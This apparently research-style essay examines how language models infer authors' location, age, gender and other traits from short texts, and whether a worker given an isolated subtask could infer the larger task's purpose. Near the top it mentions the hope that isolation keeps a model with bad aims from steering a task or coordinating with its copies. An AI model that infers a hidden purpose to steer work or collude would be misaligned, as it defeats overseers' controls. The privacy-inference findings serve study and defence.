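# What language models infer about authors and context from short text, and whether a small subtask hides the larger task

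## Why predicting text involves inferring where it came from

Some proposals for using AI systems split a large task into small pieces and give each piece to a different worker. This raises the question, in AI safety, of whether a worker who gets only one piece knows what the whole task is for. The workers would mostly be large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from an enormous body of human writing to predict how a text continues. These models can often infer things that a text does not state, such as where its author lives or when the author wrote it. If they can do that with a stranger's forum comment, they may be able to do something similar with one small piece of a task.

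Factored cognition is a method of solving a hard task by splitting it into small, mostly independent subtasks and combining the answers. *Factored Cognition*, the research organisation Ought's introduction to the idea, describes contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture" and explains them with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question, but may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Then each copy gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The second level alone has 10,000 assistants, and none of them needs to see more than a small part of the original question.

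Suppose a worker, who may be a person or a model, receives the request "Convert these temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius" and twelve numbers. This text is the fragment, meaning one subtask and whatever context comes with it. Isolation means that the worker gets only the fragment, with no parent task, sibling subtasks or memory. The purpose is what the whole task is for, perhaps a drug trial or a school exercise, and the fragment doesn't state it. But if all twelve numbers lie between 97 and 104, they are probably body temperatures, so the worker has learned something about the whole task without learning its purpose.

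Ought wanted narrow contexts mainly for training and supervision. If people deliberate in many small, explicit steps, a machine-learning system can imitate those steps. This imitation is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's approach to making AI systems do what people intend. In a later primer, also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought adds that explicit steps are easier to supervise than a final answer alone. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* gives another reason to isolate subquestions. A model that answers each one in a fresh context has less chance to rely on something misleading in the original question without its stated reasoning showing this.

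Some people also hoped that a model that didn't know the larger task couldn't shape its answer to steer that task. If so, a model with bad aims would have no target, and copies of it working on other subtasks would have no shared plan to discover.

### From the next word back to the author

During training, a language model is given the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure does not explicitly involve authors, but an author's beliefs, background and aims affect both the earlier words and the later ones. A model therefore predicts better if it infers facts about the author from the earlier words and uses them to predict the later ones.

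*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a good example. Suppose a writer claims that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the best evidence for this. To predict the next sentence, a model has to infer something about what else a person with this odd belief would believe, and knowledge about vegetables will not help much. This is so even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

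The same reasoning applies to the rest of a text's hidden context, meaning facts about its situation that the reader isn't given, such as its date, its purpose and the task it belongs to. The same line may appear in a legal contract and in a parody of one, but be followed by different text. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong named after an informal term for this ability, makes the stronger claim that who is writing is the best predictor of which tokens come next. The post offers no measurements to support that ranking, and it seems doubtful for most individual words, which probably depend more on grammar and subject. Its author also concedes that most of the evidence for truesight is anecdotal. The argument that predicting text involves inferring its author requires only that knowing the author helps.

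### The prediction as a weighted average

Write *c* for a possible hidden context. The laws of probability then give, for an ideal predictor:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ over *c* of P(next word | *c*, text so far) × P(*c* | text so far)

The right prediction is an average of the predictions that would be right in each context the text might have come from, weighted by how probable each context is given the text so far. As the text grows, the weight tends to concentrate on a few contexts, and the average moves closer to the predictions for those contexts. A trained network does not necessarily compute its prediction this way.

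Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this equation to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their account, the model has inferred a hidden "concept" that the examples share. They proved that an ideal predictor settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. The weight of every wrong concept relative to the right one then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

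The experiments used about 10 million tokens of synthetic data from a mixture of five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each move. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and the length of each. The ability did not appear when the training data held only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. So the models learned to tell sources apart when their training data came from several, but they could not apply this skill to new sources.

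Andreas tested whether a network trained to predict text infers what type of author wrote it. He generated 10,000 short, unlabelled documents for a toy encyclopedia with three types of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both. After training a small network on the text, he fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, at the fifth token of each document. The probe identified the type of author in 98 per cent of new documents. That is about the best possible accuracy if the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition. Under those assumptions, roughly 2 per cent of documents would come from an author who believes both sets but happened to draw all five propositions from the same one.

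*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looks for belief states inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A belief state is the full list of probabilities over a source's hidden states, given the symbols so far. One of the paper's examples is a source that keeps repeating a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts midway and sees 0 then 1 knows where the pattern stands, but after 1 then 0, two positions are equally likely. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two belief states lead to different predictions for the digit after that, so a good predictor has to distinguish them.

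The small transformers did keep such states apart. For a source with three hidden states, a linear map from 64 activation values recovered the fractal pattern that the theory predicts for the belief states. The pattern also appeared in activations held out of the fit, and it disappeared when the team shuffled which belief went with which input. A second source had 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next symbol. Distances between the network's activations tracked distances between the belief states closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). The team had to combine activations from all the layers to see this, because no single layer held the whole pattern.

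Shai and colleagues suggest that the users represented in a model's training data are like separate sources, so a model must infer both which user is writing and what that user is currently doing. This is an extrapolation from experiments whose sources had at most five hidden states and three symbols. For real language, the belief states would not fit into the network without compression, and nobody knows which distinctions the compression keeps. The experiments also did not test whether the network reaches its beliefs by Bayesian updating.

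*AutoElicit* (2024) reports a finding by other researchers that large language models violate the martingale property of Bayesian reasoning. Roughly, this property requires a reasoner's present prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data of the same kind, but the models' predictions drift. This is evidence that the equation is an idealisation of what the models do. A model can still lean towards the right context without getting the weights exactly right, so the violation matters less for the question about workers than it may seem.

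A second caveat is that the argument from prediction applies most directly to "base" models, which only predict text, whereas a worker in practice would usually be a chat model. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, often on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that RLHF models consistently predict text worse than the base models they came from, and that retraining them on prediction does not fully close the gap. A model that predicts text worse overall may still have kept what it learned about authors, however, and the next example involves a chat model.

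### The hook turn

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) opens with a made-up comment written to resemble real ones on Reddit. The writer complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they get stuck "waiting for a hook turn" (a right turn made from the left-hand side of the road). OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, saying that hook turns are particularly common there.

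Bayes' rule shows how much those two words raise the probability that a commenter is from Melbourne. Suppose, using invented figures, that one comment in 500 on the forum comes from Melbourne. This is the base rate, or prior, which is how common an answer is before anyone reads the text. Suppose also that a Melburnian's comment is a complaint about hook turns 1 time in 10,000, and anyone else's is 1 time in 10 million. Out of 5 billion comments, Melburnians wrote 10 million, including 1,000 complaints about hook turns. Everyone else wrote 4.99 billion, including 499 such complaints. Melburnians therefore wrote 1,000 of the 1,499 complaints, or about 67 per cent.

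It is quicker to do this with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that the commenter is from Melbourne are 1 to 499. A Melburnian is 1,000 times as likely as anyone else to write this comment, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1,000 to 499, or about 2 to 1, that the commenter is from Melbourne.

Likelihood ratios are often easier to handle in bits. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, and one bit of evidence for an answer doubles its odds. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, so a ratio of 1,000 is about 10 bits. The first nine bits raise the probability of Melbourne from 1 in 500 to roughly even, and the tenth brings the odds to about 2 to 1. Bits from independent cues add up, so a second cue worth two bits would bring the odds to about 8 to 1, a probability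 of 89 per cent. But cues in the same short text are seldom independent, so adding their bits tends to overstate the total.

The answer depends heavily on the invented inputs. If people outside Melbourne complained about hook turns ten times as often, at 1 in a million, the ratio would fall to 100 and the probability of Melbourne to about 17 per cent. Melbourne could still be the best single guess if the remaining 83 per cent were spread over many other places. A model may therefore name the right city while giving it a low probability, and counting correct first guesses does not distinguish such answers from confident ones.

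### Stated facts, local knowledge and style

Text can contain three kinds of cue about its writer. The plainest is a stated fact, such as "as a German engineer", which gives a nationality and a job with almost no inference. The second is topic and local knowledge, such as "hook turn". The writer does not mention a city, but the subject of the complaint is much more common in one city than elsewhere. The third is style, which includes word choice, syntax, typical errors and sentence rhythm. Style can point to a first language or an education whatever the text is about.

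Different kinds of editing remove different kinds of clues. Software can find and delete place names and ages, but when Staab and colleagues ran a commercial anonymisation tool over real comments, GPT-4 could still infer many attributes from what remained, such as regional slang and context. Paraphrasing changes the style but can keep the mention of a hook turn. *Truesight* proposes a benchmark for this kind of inference but reports no results. It aims to control for stated facts and named entities, which it calls "boring explanations", because its author mainly wants to know what a model can tell from style alone.

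A worker with a fragment can infer the larger task's purpose from an obvious clue, such as a company's name, as well as from a subtle one. The type of clue matters because some are easier to remove than others. The person who splits the task can often remove stated facts, but the topic is harder to hide because the worker needs the content to do the job. For example, a worker has to see body temperatures to convert them. How much the style reveals depends on who wrote the subtask. *Truesight* points out that if the person behind the whole task wrote it, even a carefully sanitised question is a sample of that person's writing, typos included. If a model wrote it, most of that person's style may be gone.

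### What a text contains, what a model infers and what it says

Here, a text contains a fact about its origin if a reader with enough knowledge could use the text to guess that fact more accurately than from the base rate alone. A given model may still fail to infer the fact. For example, a model whose training data lacked the phrase "hook turn" would not pick up the clue in the comment, although the comment contains just as much information. A model may also infer that the comment came from Melbourne without saying so, and reply only with sympathy about the traffic.

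A model's statements can differ from its inferences. It can name a city only because someone demanded an answer and the city is a common one, without using any evidence from the text. It can also use an inference that it never states. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One unit came to track whether a reviewer was pleased, and it matched the positive or negative ratings of a separate set of film reviews with 92 per cent accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or a low value, the network generated favourable or hostile reviews. Its estimate of the reviewer's opinion affected what it wrote, even though nobody had asked it to state that opinion.

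So a worker's silence about the purpose of a task is weak evidence that it has not inferred one. Researchers have to draw the inference out through prompting or measurement, which is called elicitation. *Truesight* recommends making the model choose from a fixed list of answers, or reading the probabilities it assigns to each answer, because chat training may have taught it that guessing at people's backgrounds is rude. A linear probe does not use the model's answer at all. All of these methods can also show more than an ordinary worker would act on. For example, asking "where does this author live?" directs a model to look for clues, but a worker converting twelve temperatures is never asked that.

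## Reddit comments: inferring location, age, occupation and income

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a text's author, such as location or age, that the text does not state. Staab and colleagues describe their 2023 work as the first comprehensive study of attribute inference in pretrained language models. In their main experiment, they gave real Reddit comments to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the models to act as expert investigators in a guessing game, and asked for facts about the commenters.

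The researchers started with more than a billion Reddit posts from 2012 to early 2016. They kept comments from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), which left about 50 million comments by 1.6 million users. From these they built a dataset of 520 users with 5,814 comments. Two of the researchers spent a combined 112 hours reading the profiles and recording what they could infer about each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

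Each label has a certainty score and a hardness score, both from 1 to 5. At hardness level 1, the text states the fact ("I am 19 years old"). Level 2 takes one easy step, as when someone mentions a wife and a second child on the way. Level 3 needs some reasoning, such as working out that a person who finished high school five years ago is probably between 20 and 23. Level 4 requires looking something up, such as the town with a particular ice-cream place. Level 5 takes searching and reasoning, for example matching a street intersection with the date when a state legalised cannabis.

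Each model received all of a user's comments, with their dates, and had to reason step by step before giving three guesses per attribute. The labellers could see which subreddit a comment came from and use search engines, but the models could not. An age guess counted as correct if it was within five years of the label, and a location guess did not count if it was less specific than the label ("Ohio" for Cleveland).

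### What GPT-4 got right

GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label in 85.5 per cent of cases (top-1 accuracy), and one of its three guesses matched in 95.2 per cent. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Llama-2 scored 51 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 66 per cent with 70 billion.

| Attribute | Profiles with a usable label | Share of the 520 profiles | GPT-4 top-1 accuracy |
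|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 54% | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | 45% | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 32% | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 23% | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 22% | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 14% | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 8% | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 8% | 62.5% |

The location score is the most impressive, because the model had to name a place without a list to choose from. Sex had two options and relationship status had four, so guessing from base rates alone would get many of those right. These two attributes make up 42 per cent of the labels and raise the overall score. If all eight attributes counted equally, GPT-4's average would be 81 per cent.

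"Accuracy" here means agreement with a human reader, since nobody asked the Reddit users. A second reader labelled about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 labels. Most of the disagreements were near misses, such as Boston and Massachusetts. GPT-4's accuracy on those 222 agreed labels was 92.7 per cent. But a comment that misled both readers could mislead GPT-4 in the same way, and its error would be counted as correct.

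A smaller test avoids this problem. It used 100 tweets from each of about 1,900 Twitter users. The dataset recorded each user's sex and had equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 inferred sex correctly for 90.2 per cent of the users. The best system in a 2018 competition, trained for this one task, had reached 82.2 per cent on a comparable set of users.

Staab and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the comments in training. They gave the models the first part of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced a few well-known jokes, web addresses and other widely copied text, but otherwise did not reproduce the comments. So the models had to rely on what the comments contained and general knowledge about people and places.

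### What survives redaction

Staab and colleagues tested redaction with a commercial Microsoft tool that detected places, people, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money and replaced them with asterisks. They set it to redact even doubtful detections. Even so, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86 to about 55 per cent.

The tool covered five of the eight attributes: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. The label counts below are derived from the breakdown in the paper's appendix and affect how to interpret the last two rows.

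| Hardness | Labels | Accuracy before redaction | Accuracy after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

After redaction, the facts that had been easiest to see were the hardest for GPT-4 to recover. This makes sense because level 1 items usually depend on a number or a name, which is what the software looks for. Level 3 items require reasoning from other clues, such as dialect or a memory of school. Level 4 is an exception because many of its items also depend on a name, such as a local event or drink that a reader would have to look up.

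Only 13 labels support the paper's emphasis on how little redaction helped at level 5. GPT-4 got nine right before redaction and eight after, so the 7.7-point fall reflects one answer. The steady decline from level 1 to level 3 is based on 456 labels and is much better evidence that redaction misses indirect cues.

*Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what such software overlooks. A Reddit user calls the "left shark" thing hilarious and mentions walking over to see it live after final exams. The comment contains no place name, but the left shark was a dancer in the half-time show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer was probably living there.

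In another of their examples, someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. If the software deletes "25", a reader can still work out the year of birth from the iPhone's release, and then the age from the date of the comment. If it deletes the part about the iPhone instead, the stated age remains. Deleting one cue does little when another leads to the same answer. The same would apply to someone who removed names from fragments before giving them to workers.

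### Which users and which facts the score covers

The figure of 85.5 per cent is far higher than the chance that GPT-4 can infer a given fact about a given Reddit user, because of how the dataset was created.

First, the researchers picked subreddits where people were likely to reveal personal information. They asked GPT-4 for forums used mainly by people with a particular attribute and filtered its suggestions. The list includes forums for Houston, plumbers, divorced men and old people. A comment in the Houston forum is much more likely to mention something about Houston than a comment about a video game is. The researchers also told the labellers that their goal was to curate profiles that contained personal information.

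The labels were selective too. With 520 profiles and eight attributes, there were 4,160 possible labels. The labellers recorded 1,184 and were at least "quite certain" of 1,066, about 26 per cent of the total. The test scored GPT-4 only on those 1,066. For the other three quarters, the labellers, who could use a search engine, either found nothing or weren't sure. Of the 1,184 labels, 311 were rated hardness 1, meaning the user had more or less stated the fact.

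GPT-4's first guess matched about 911 labels, or 22 per cent of the 4,160 facts. For income, it matched the label in 25 of the 520 profiles, about 5 per cent. These percentages are lower bounds, because GPT-4 would also have guessed some of the unlabelled facts correctly, if only by luck. Still, I think 22 per cent is a better first estimate than 85 per cent of how much these profiles revealed, even though they came from forums chosen because people reveal personal details there.

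The selection also works in the other direction, because a benchmark built from what people can infer leaves out anything that only a model can infer, such as a fact revealed by a pattern of style too faint for a reader to notice. The data suggests that this happens. GPT-4 correctly inferred, from the text alone, many of the 51 facts that the labellers could infer only because they saw the subreddit names.

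Profiles averaged about 11 comments. Most were under 4,000 characters, and the longest was about 12,000. Each comment is another chance for a person to mention a detail such as a bus route or a school year, and the model can combine these details. Profiles with five or fewer comments were the most common, so some of the test was closer to a single snippet, but the headline figure combines short and long profiles.

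### One comment at a time

A worker who sees one fragment of a task is more like someone reading a single comment than someone reading a whole profile. To protect privacy, Staab and colleagues published 525 synthetic examples instead of the real profiles. In each, one chatbot asks a question and another, playing an invented person, gives a single answer. Given both the question and the answer, GPT-4 inferred the intended attribute in 73.7 per cent of cases. Its accuracy fell from 94.7 per cent on the easiest examples (hardness 1) to 64.7 per cent on the hardest (hardness 5).

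This shows that a short text can be enough if it contains a cue. It is little evidence of how often short texts contain one, because the researchers told the chatbot that answered to be specific and to let its profile show strongly, and they threw out examples that lacked the intended attribute.

SynthPAI, a dataset that Hanna Yukhymenko and colleagues released in 2024, has the same limitation on a larger scale. Language models playing invented people with known attributes wrote its Reddit-style threads, and the comments are labelled with what a reader could infer. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) used 32 of these comments, and some of the labels are surprising. "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" is labelled as revealing that the writer is single, and a remark that eating out now feels like a luxury is labelled as revealing a middle income.

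The labels are correct in that the invented writer was single, but many married people also have trouble with laundry. One model may have written the comment from a stereotype, and another may then use the same stereotype to infer the answer. Inferences made this way would score well on SynthPAI but be much less accurate for real people.

Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, tried to infer traits of Reddit users from single real comments. They took the comments from PANDORA, a collection by users who had stated their own sex, age, country or personality type. They turned each comment into a list of numbers with a small text-embedding model and trained simple classifiers on the result, eventually using more than a million comments. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a classifier does on each group. The classifiers scored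 higher than a rule that always guesses the most common group, by about 0.25 for sex and 0.24 for whether the writer was under 25.

Those gains are smaller than they sound. If the two groups are equal in size, always guessing the same one gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, while tossing a coin gives 0.50. A gain of 0.25 over the fixed guess is therefore a score of about 0.58, which is not far above the coin toss. Being right 58 or 59 per cent of the time on an even split provides about half a bit of evidence. The researchers had also searched for promising pairs of subreddit and trait before the final run, which would tend to raise the average.

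A large language model would probably infer more from the same comments than these classifiers did, so half a bit is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of the information in one comment. Still, the figure suggests that a typical real comment reveals much less about its author than the benchmark examples do.

### Newer models

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested several later models on the 525 synthetic examples and on SynthPAI. GPT-4o scored 71 per cent on both sets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 per cent on both. Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters scored 56 per cent on the synthetic examples and 45 per cent on SynthPAI.

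The gap between small and large models persists, but the later large models did no better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The comments may not contain enough information for anyone to score much higher. Differences in prompts and scoring could also hide some progress, and newer models might do better.

Comparisons between papers need care. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used DeepSeek-V3.2 in its main experiments, reports 33 per cent accuracy for location on SynthPAI. Yan and colleagues report 74 per cent for location with Llama-2 13B, a far weaker model, on examples from the two synthetic datasets. The older model is unlikely to be that much better, so the two teams probably used different examples or different criteria for a correct place.

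### Rewriting instead of redacting

A model that can find indirect cues can also help remove them. In their 2024 paper, Staab and colleagues used two models in a loop. The first tries to infer the author's attributes and explains its reasoning, and the second rewrites the passages that revealed them. The first then tries again on the new text, without seeing the old one, until it fails or the loop reaches its round limit. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex, and the second addressed subtler wording that the model had used instead.

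After three rounds, the model's accuracy had fallen from 66.3 to 45.3 per cent. The loop beat the commercial tools on privacy and readability, but the model could still infer much of the personal information.

Yan and colleagues' method, TRACE, identifies more precisely which words reveal an attribute. It combines a small model's attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to the model's next prediction, with a written chain of reasoning from the text to the attribute. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, its own accuracy at inferring attributes fell from 71 to 27 per cent on the 525 synthetic examples and from 71 to 34 per cent on SynthPAI.

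Rewriting hides some attributes much better than others. With TRACE as the defence and Llama-2 13B as the model inferring the attributes, accuracy fell from 74 to 7 per cent for location and from 51 to 17 for occupation, but only from 36 to 24 for age and from 51 to 41 for income. Shen and colleagues found something similar on a dataset they call PersonalReddit, which is apparently the released synthetic set, since they describe it as question-and-answer pairs. Income accuracy there was 74 per cent on the original text and 76 per cent after redaction, and none of the rewriting methods brought it below 65.

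One explanation is that clues to income are spread thinly through a text and are hard to remove. Another is that the model didn't need them, because income has only five options and a model that always picks the most likely one will score the same however the text is changed. An accuracy figure can therefore mislead without a base rate. The 74 per cent for income looks like strong inference, but it hardly changed when the evidence was removed.

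In the same experiments by Shen and colleagues, automatic paraphrasing lowered overall accuracy only from 65 to 61 per cent on the question-and-answer pairs and from 61 to 58 per cent on SynthPAI. Rewording should have lowered accuracy more if the models had relied mainly on style, so they seem to have relied mostly on content in these texts.

Yan and colleagues also tried a defence that kept the comment's wording but appended a string of tokens, found by trial and error, that makes a model start its answer with a refusal. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57 per cent to zero. But the comment still contained every cue, and a model that refuses to answer may still have detected them.

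### How well people judge what a text reveals

Someone who splits up a task to hide its purpose has to judge what each fragment gives away. Wang and colleagues tested a similar skill in 240 US adults. Each participant read four SynthPAI comments and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of the eight attributes. Every comment had one attribute that a model could infer, though the participants didn't know this.

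On average, participants recognised the right attribute 48 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues put chance at 40 per cent, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. But a participant who rated everything as likely would have scored 100 per cent, so this measure partly reflects how readily people say yes. A second score, which gave equal weight to spotting the right attribute and ruling out the other seven, averaged 0.58. A participant who ignored the text but never chose the neutral rating would average 0.5. On both measures, participants did only a little better than they would have without reading the comment.

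Participants did best on location, which 67 per cent recognised, and worst on occupation, at 21 per cent. In one occupation comment, labelled taxi driver, the writer said that since turning 30 they got more respect from people when "driving them around". Participants also expected inferences that the dataset marked as impossible, so they had trouble telling which facts were exposed and were not simply too trusting.

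Then the researchers revealed the attribute and asked the participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. A model could no longer infer the attribute from 28 per cent of the rewrites. ChatGPT, given the same instructions, succeeded in 50 per cent. Among the comments where it found something to change, Rescriber, a tool built to remove explicit personal details, succeeded in 24 per cent when it substituted placeholders and 12 per cent when it substituted vaguer terms.

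Paraphrasing was the participants' most common approach and the least effective. In a sample of 124 rewrites, it worked 37 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for deleting the revealing words and 67 per cent for replacing them with something more general. The researchers chose similar numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing strategies. One participant turned the taxi driver's comment into a remark about giving people rides, which left the clue intact. ChatGPT replaced the driving with "interacting with them", which worked but removed the detail the comment was about.

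## Essays and chats: how accuracy depends on the attribute and the length of text

The Reddit study scored GPT-4 only on facts that a human reader had already found in the comments. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 study by a researcher who writes as eggsyntax, used a stricter test. It scored guesses about every author, whether or not the text revealed anything, against what the authors reported about themselves.

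The texts came from OKCupid, a dating site whose users in 2012 wrote short essays about their lives and tastes. GPT-3.5 read about 300 words by each author and picked an answer from a short list, such as "male or female". Most runs used 300 authors, so chance could move each accuracy figure by about five percentage points.

| Attribute | Base rate | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Share of base-rate mistakes removed |
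|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 72% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 55% |
| Education (college or not) | 55.6% | 79% | 53% |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53.2% | 66% | 27% |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 67% | none |

The last column, calculated from the other two, compares the model's mistakes with those of someone who always gives the most common answer. For gender, that person would make about 50 mistakes per 100 authors. GPT-3.5 made 14, or 72 per cent fewer.

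Accuracy was good for gender, ethnicity and education. For age, it was only 13 points above the base rate, perhaps because so many users of a dating site are close to 30, and people just below the cutoff between 30 and 31 write much like people just above it.

GPT-3.5 would have guessed sexuality more accurately by ignoring the essays and answering "straight" every time. In the Gallup figures that eggsyntax used, 3.7 per cent of people are gay, or odds of about 1 to 26. A clue that is four times as common in gay authors' essays as in straight authors' raises the probability only to about 13 per cent, so "straight" is still the best guess. Reaching even odds takes nearly five bits of evidence, and GPT-3.5 must often have chosen another answer on much less.

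### Accuracy and confidence

eggsyntax also looked at the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to each answer, using the Brier score. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better and confident mistakes cost the most. In the version used here, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

On age, GPT-3.5 scored 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.50 for a forecast that repeats the base rates, even though its answers were right more often. Overconfidence can cause this. A model that is right 66 per cent of the time scores 0.68 if it always assigns its answer a probability of 100 per cent, but 0.45 if it gives the same answers with a probability of 66 per cent.

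eggsyntax calibrated the model's probabilities by fitting a curve that replaces each stated probability with one closer to how often the model is right at that level of confidence. The curve never reverses the order of two cases, so the model's first choice usually stays the same. After calibration, the Brier score for age fell from 0.53 to 0.31, while accuracy rose only from 66 to 67 per cent. Averaged over the five attributes, the Brier score fell from 0.35 to 0.24 and accuracy rose by one percentage point. Nobody calibrates a worker that infers something from a fragment, so the uncalibrated scores are more relevant here.

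The Brier scores also show a problem with the base rates, which describe the general population rather than this site's users. For sexuality, the base-rate forecast scored 0.29. It would get that score if about 16 per cent of the authors were gay or bisexual, and always answering "straight" would then be right about 84 per cent of the time, still far more often than the model's 67 per cent. The problem is more serious for education, where the forecast scored 0.58. With two possible answers, a forecast that matches the sample cannot score worse than 0.50. The site's users therefore probably differed from the population in education, and always guessing the more common answer among them might have come closer to the model's 79 per cent than the table suggests.

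### Giveaways and training data

To see whether GPT-3.5 was just finding words that state the author's gender, eggsyntax removed every profile that contained such a word. Accuracy on gender fell only from 90 to 88 per cent.

GPT-3.5 might also have seen the essays in training. To check this, eggsyntax tested it on student essays too recent to have been in its training data, and accuracy on gender fell to 80 per cent. The students were writing on set topics instead of describing themselves to a possible partner, which may explain all of the drop, so memorisation seems to have contributed little.

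The other attributes had no such checks. Two of the five sample profiles in the post mention going to college, so part of the education score probably comes from stated facts. eggsyntax also briefly tried a 2024 version of GPT-4 and, surprisingly, found no clear improvement.

Models can beat people at inferring an author's gender. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Five native English speakers with a lot of reading and writing experience were right on 60 per cent of 100 pairs, where chance is 50 per cent. A Llama model given correctly labelled examples scored 80 per cent.

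The model did equally well without any correct labels. In the team's method, a model labels the examples itself and searches for labels that are consistent and help predict one another. A commercial chat model that simply answered the question did worse, and so did a model prompted with the human readers' labels. Asking a model a plain question can therefore understate what it can infer.

Choosing between two posts is easier than judging one. If the clues to gender follow bell curves of equal width for men and women, 80 per cent accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 72 per cent on single posts. The blog collection is public and dates from 2006, so Llama may have seen some of the posts in training. The team could not check this.

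### What a chatbot represents about its user

All these tests involved asking the model about the author. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead examined the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model, during ordinary conversations. The researchers used chatbots to write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes on the activations to tell the groups apart. The best probes classified 94 to 98 per cent of held-out conversations correctly.

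For those probes, the team added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and read the activations at the added sentence's final word. This is a kind of elicitation, since the added sentence points the model towards the attribute. A second set of probes read the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing added, and still reached 91 to 96 per cent. The information was therefore available while the model was only preparing to reply.

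The chatbot's representation of the user could also affect the reply. When the team used the second set of probes to push the activations towards one group or another, the answers changed to suit that group for 93 to 100 per cent of the test questions, depending on the attribute. In one case, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the team made it represent the user as poorer, it replied that there were no direct flights.

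Next, 19 people used the chatbot to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine, while a dashboard showed the probes' readings for part of the session. Average accuracy across age, gender and education rose from about 55 per cent at the start (according to eggsyntax's summary) to 78 per cent after six turns. The team did not ask about socioeconomic status, so they could not measure that probe's accuracy on real users.

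The rise suggests that later messages added information, but 78 per cent is lower than the roughly 86 per cent that someone would have scored by calling every participant an adult, college-educated woman. All 19 participants had degrees, and 17 were between 18 and 34, well within the probes' "adult" group of 18 to 64. The comparison is rough because not everyone chatted for six turns. The participants could also see the readings, which may have changed how they wrote.

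Like the SynthPAI comments, the synthetic training conversations may rely on stereotypes. The chatbot that wrote them was prompted to make sure they reflected the user's gender. The probe trained on them classified one woman as a man after she asked for camping ideas, and another after she said she didn't own any dresses. Averaged over all turns, its accuracy was 70 per cent for men and 59 per cent for women.

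A newer experiment has the same limitation. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the ages of the 300 invented authors in SynthPAI without access to their text, using 8,192 numbers that make up less than 0.2 per cent of a Qwen model's internal state. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age.

### Personality is much harder

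In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 1,000 Facebook users on five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. For each user, the models read 200 status updates, totaling about 3,400 words. The ratings correlated with the users' own questionnaire scores at .29 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

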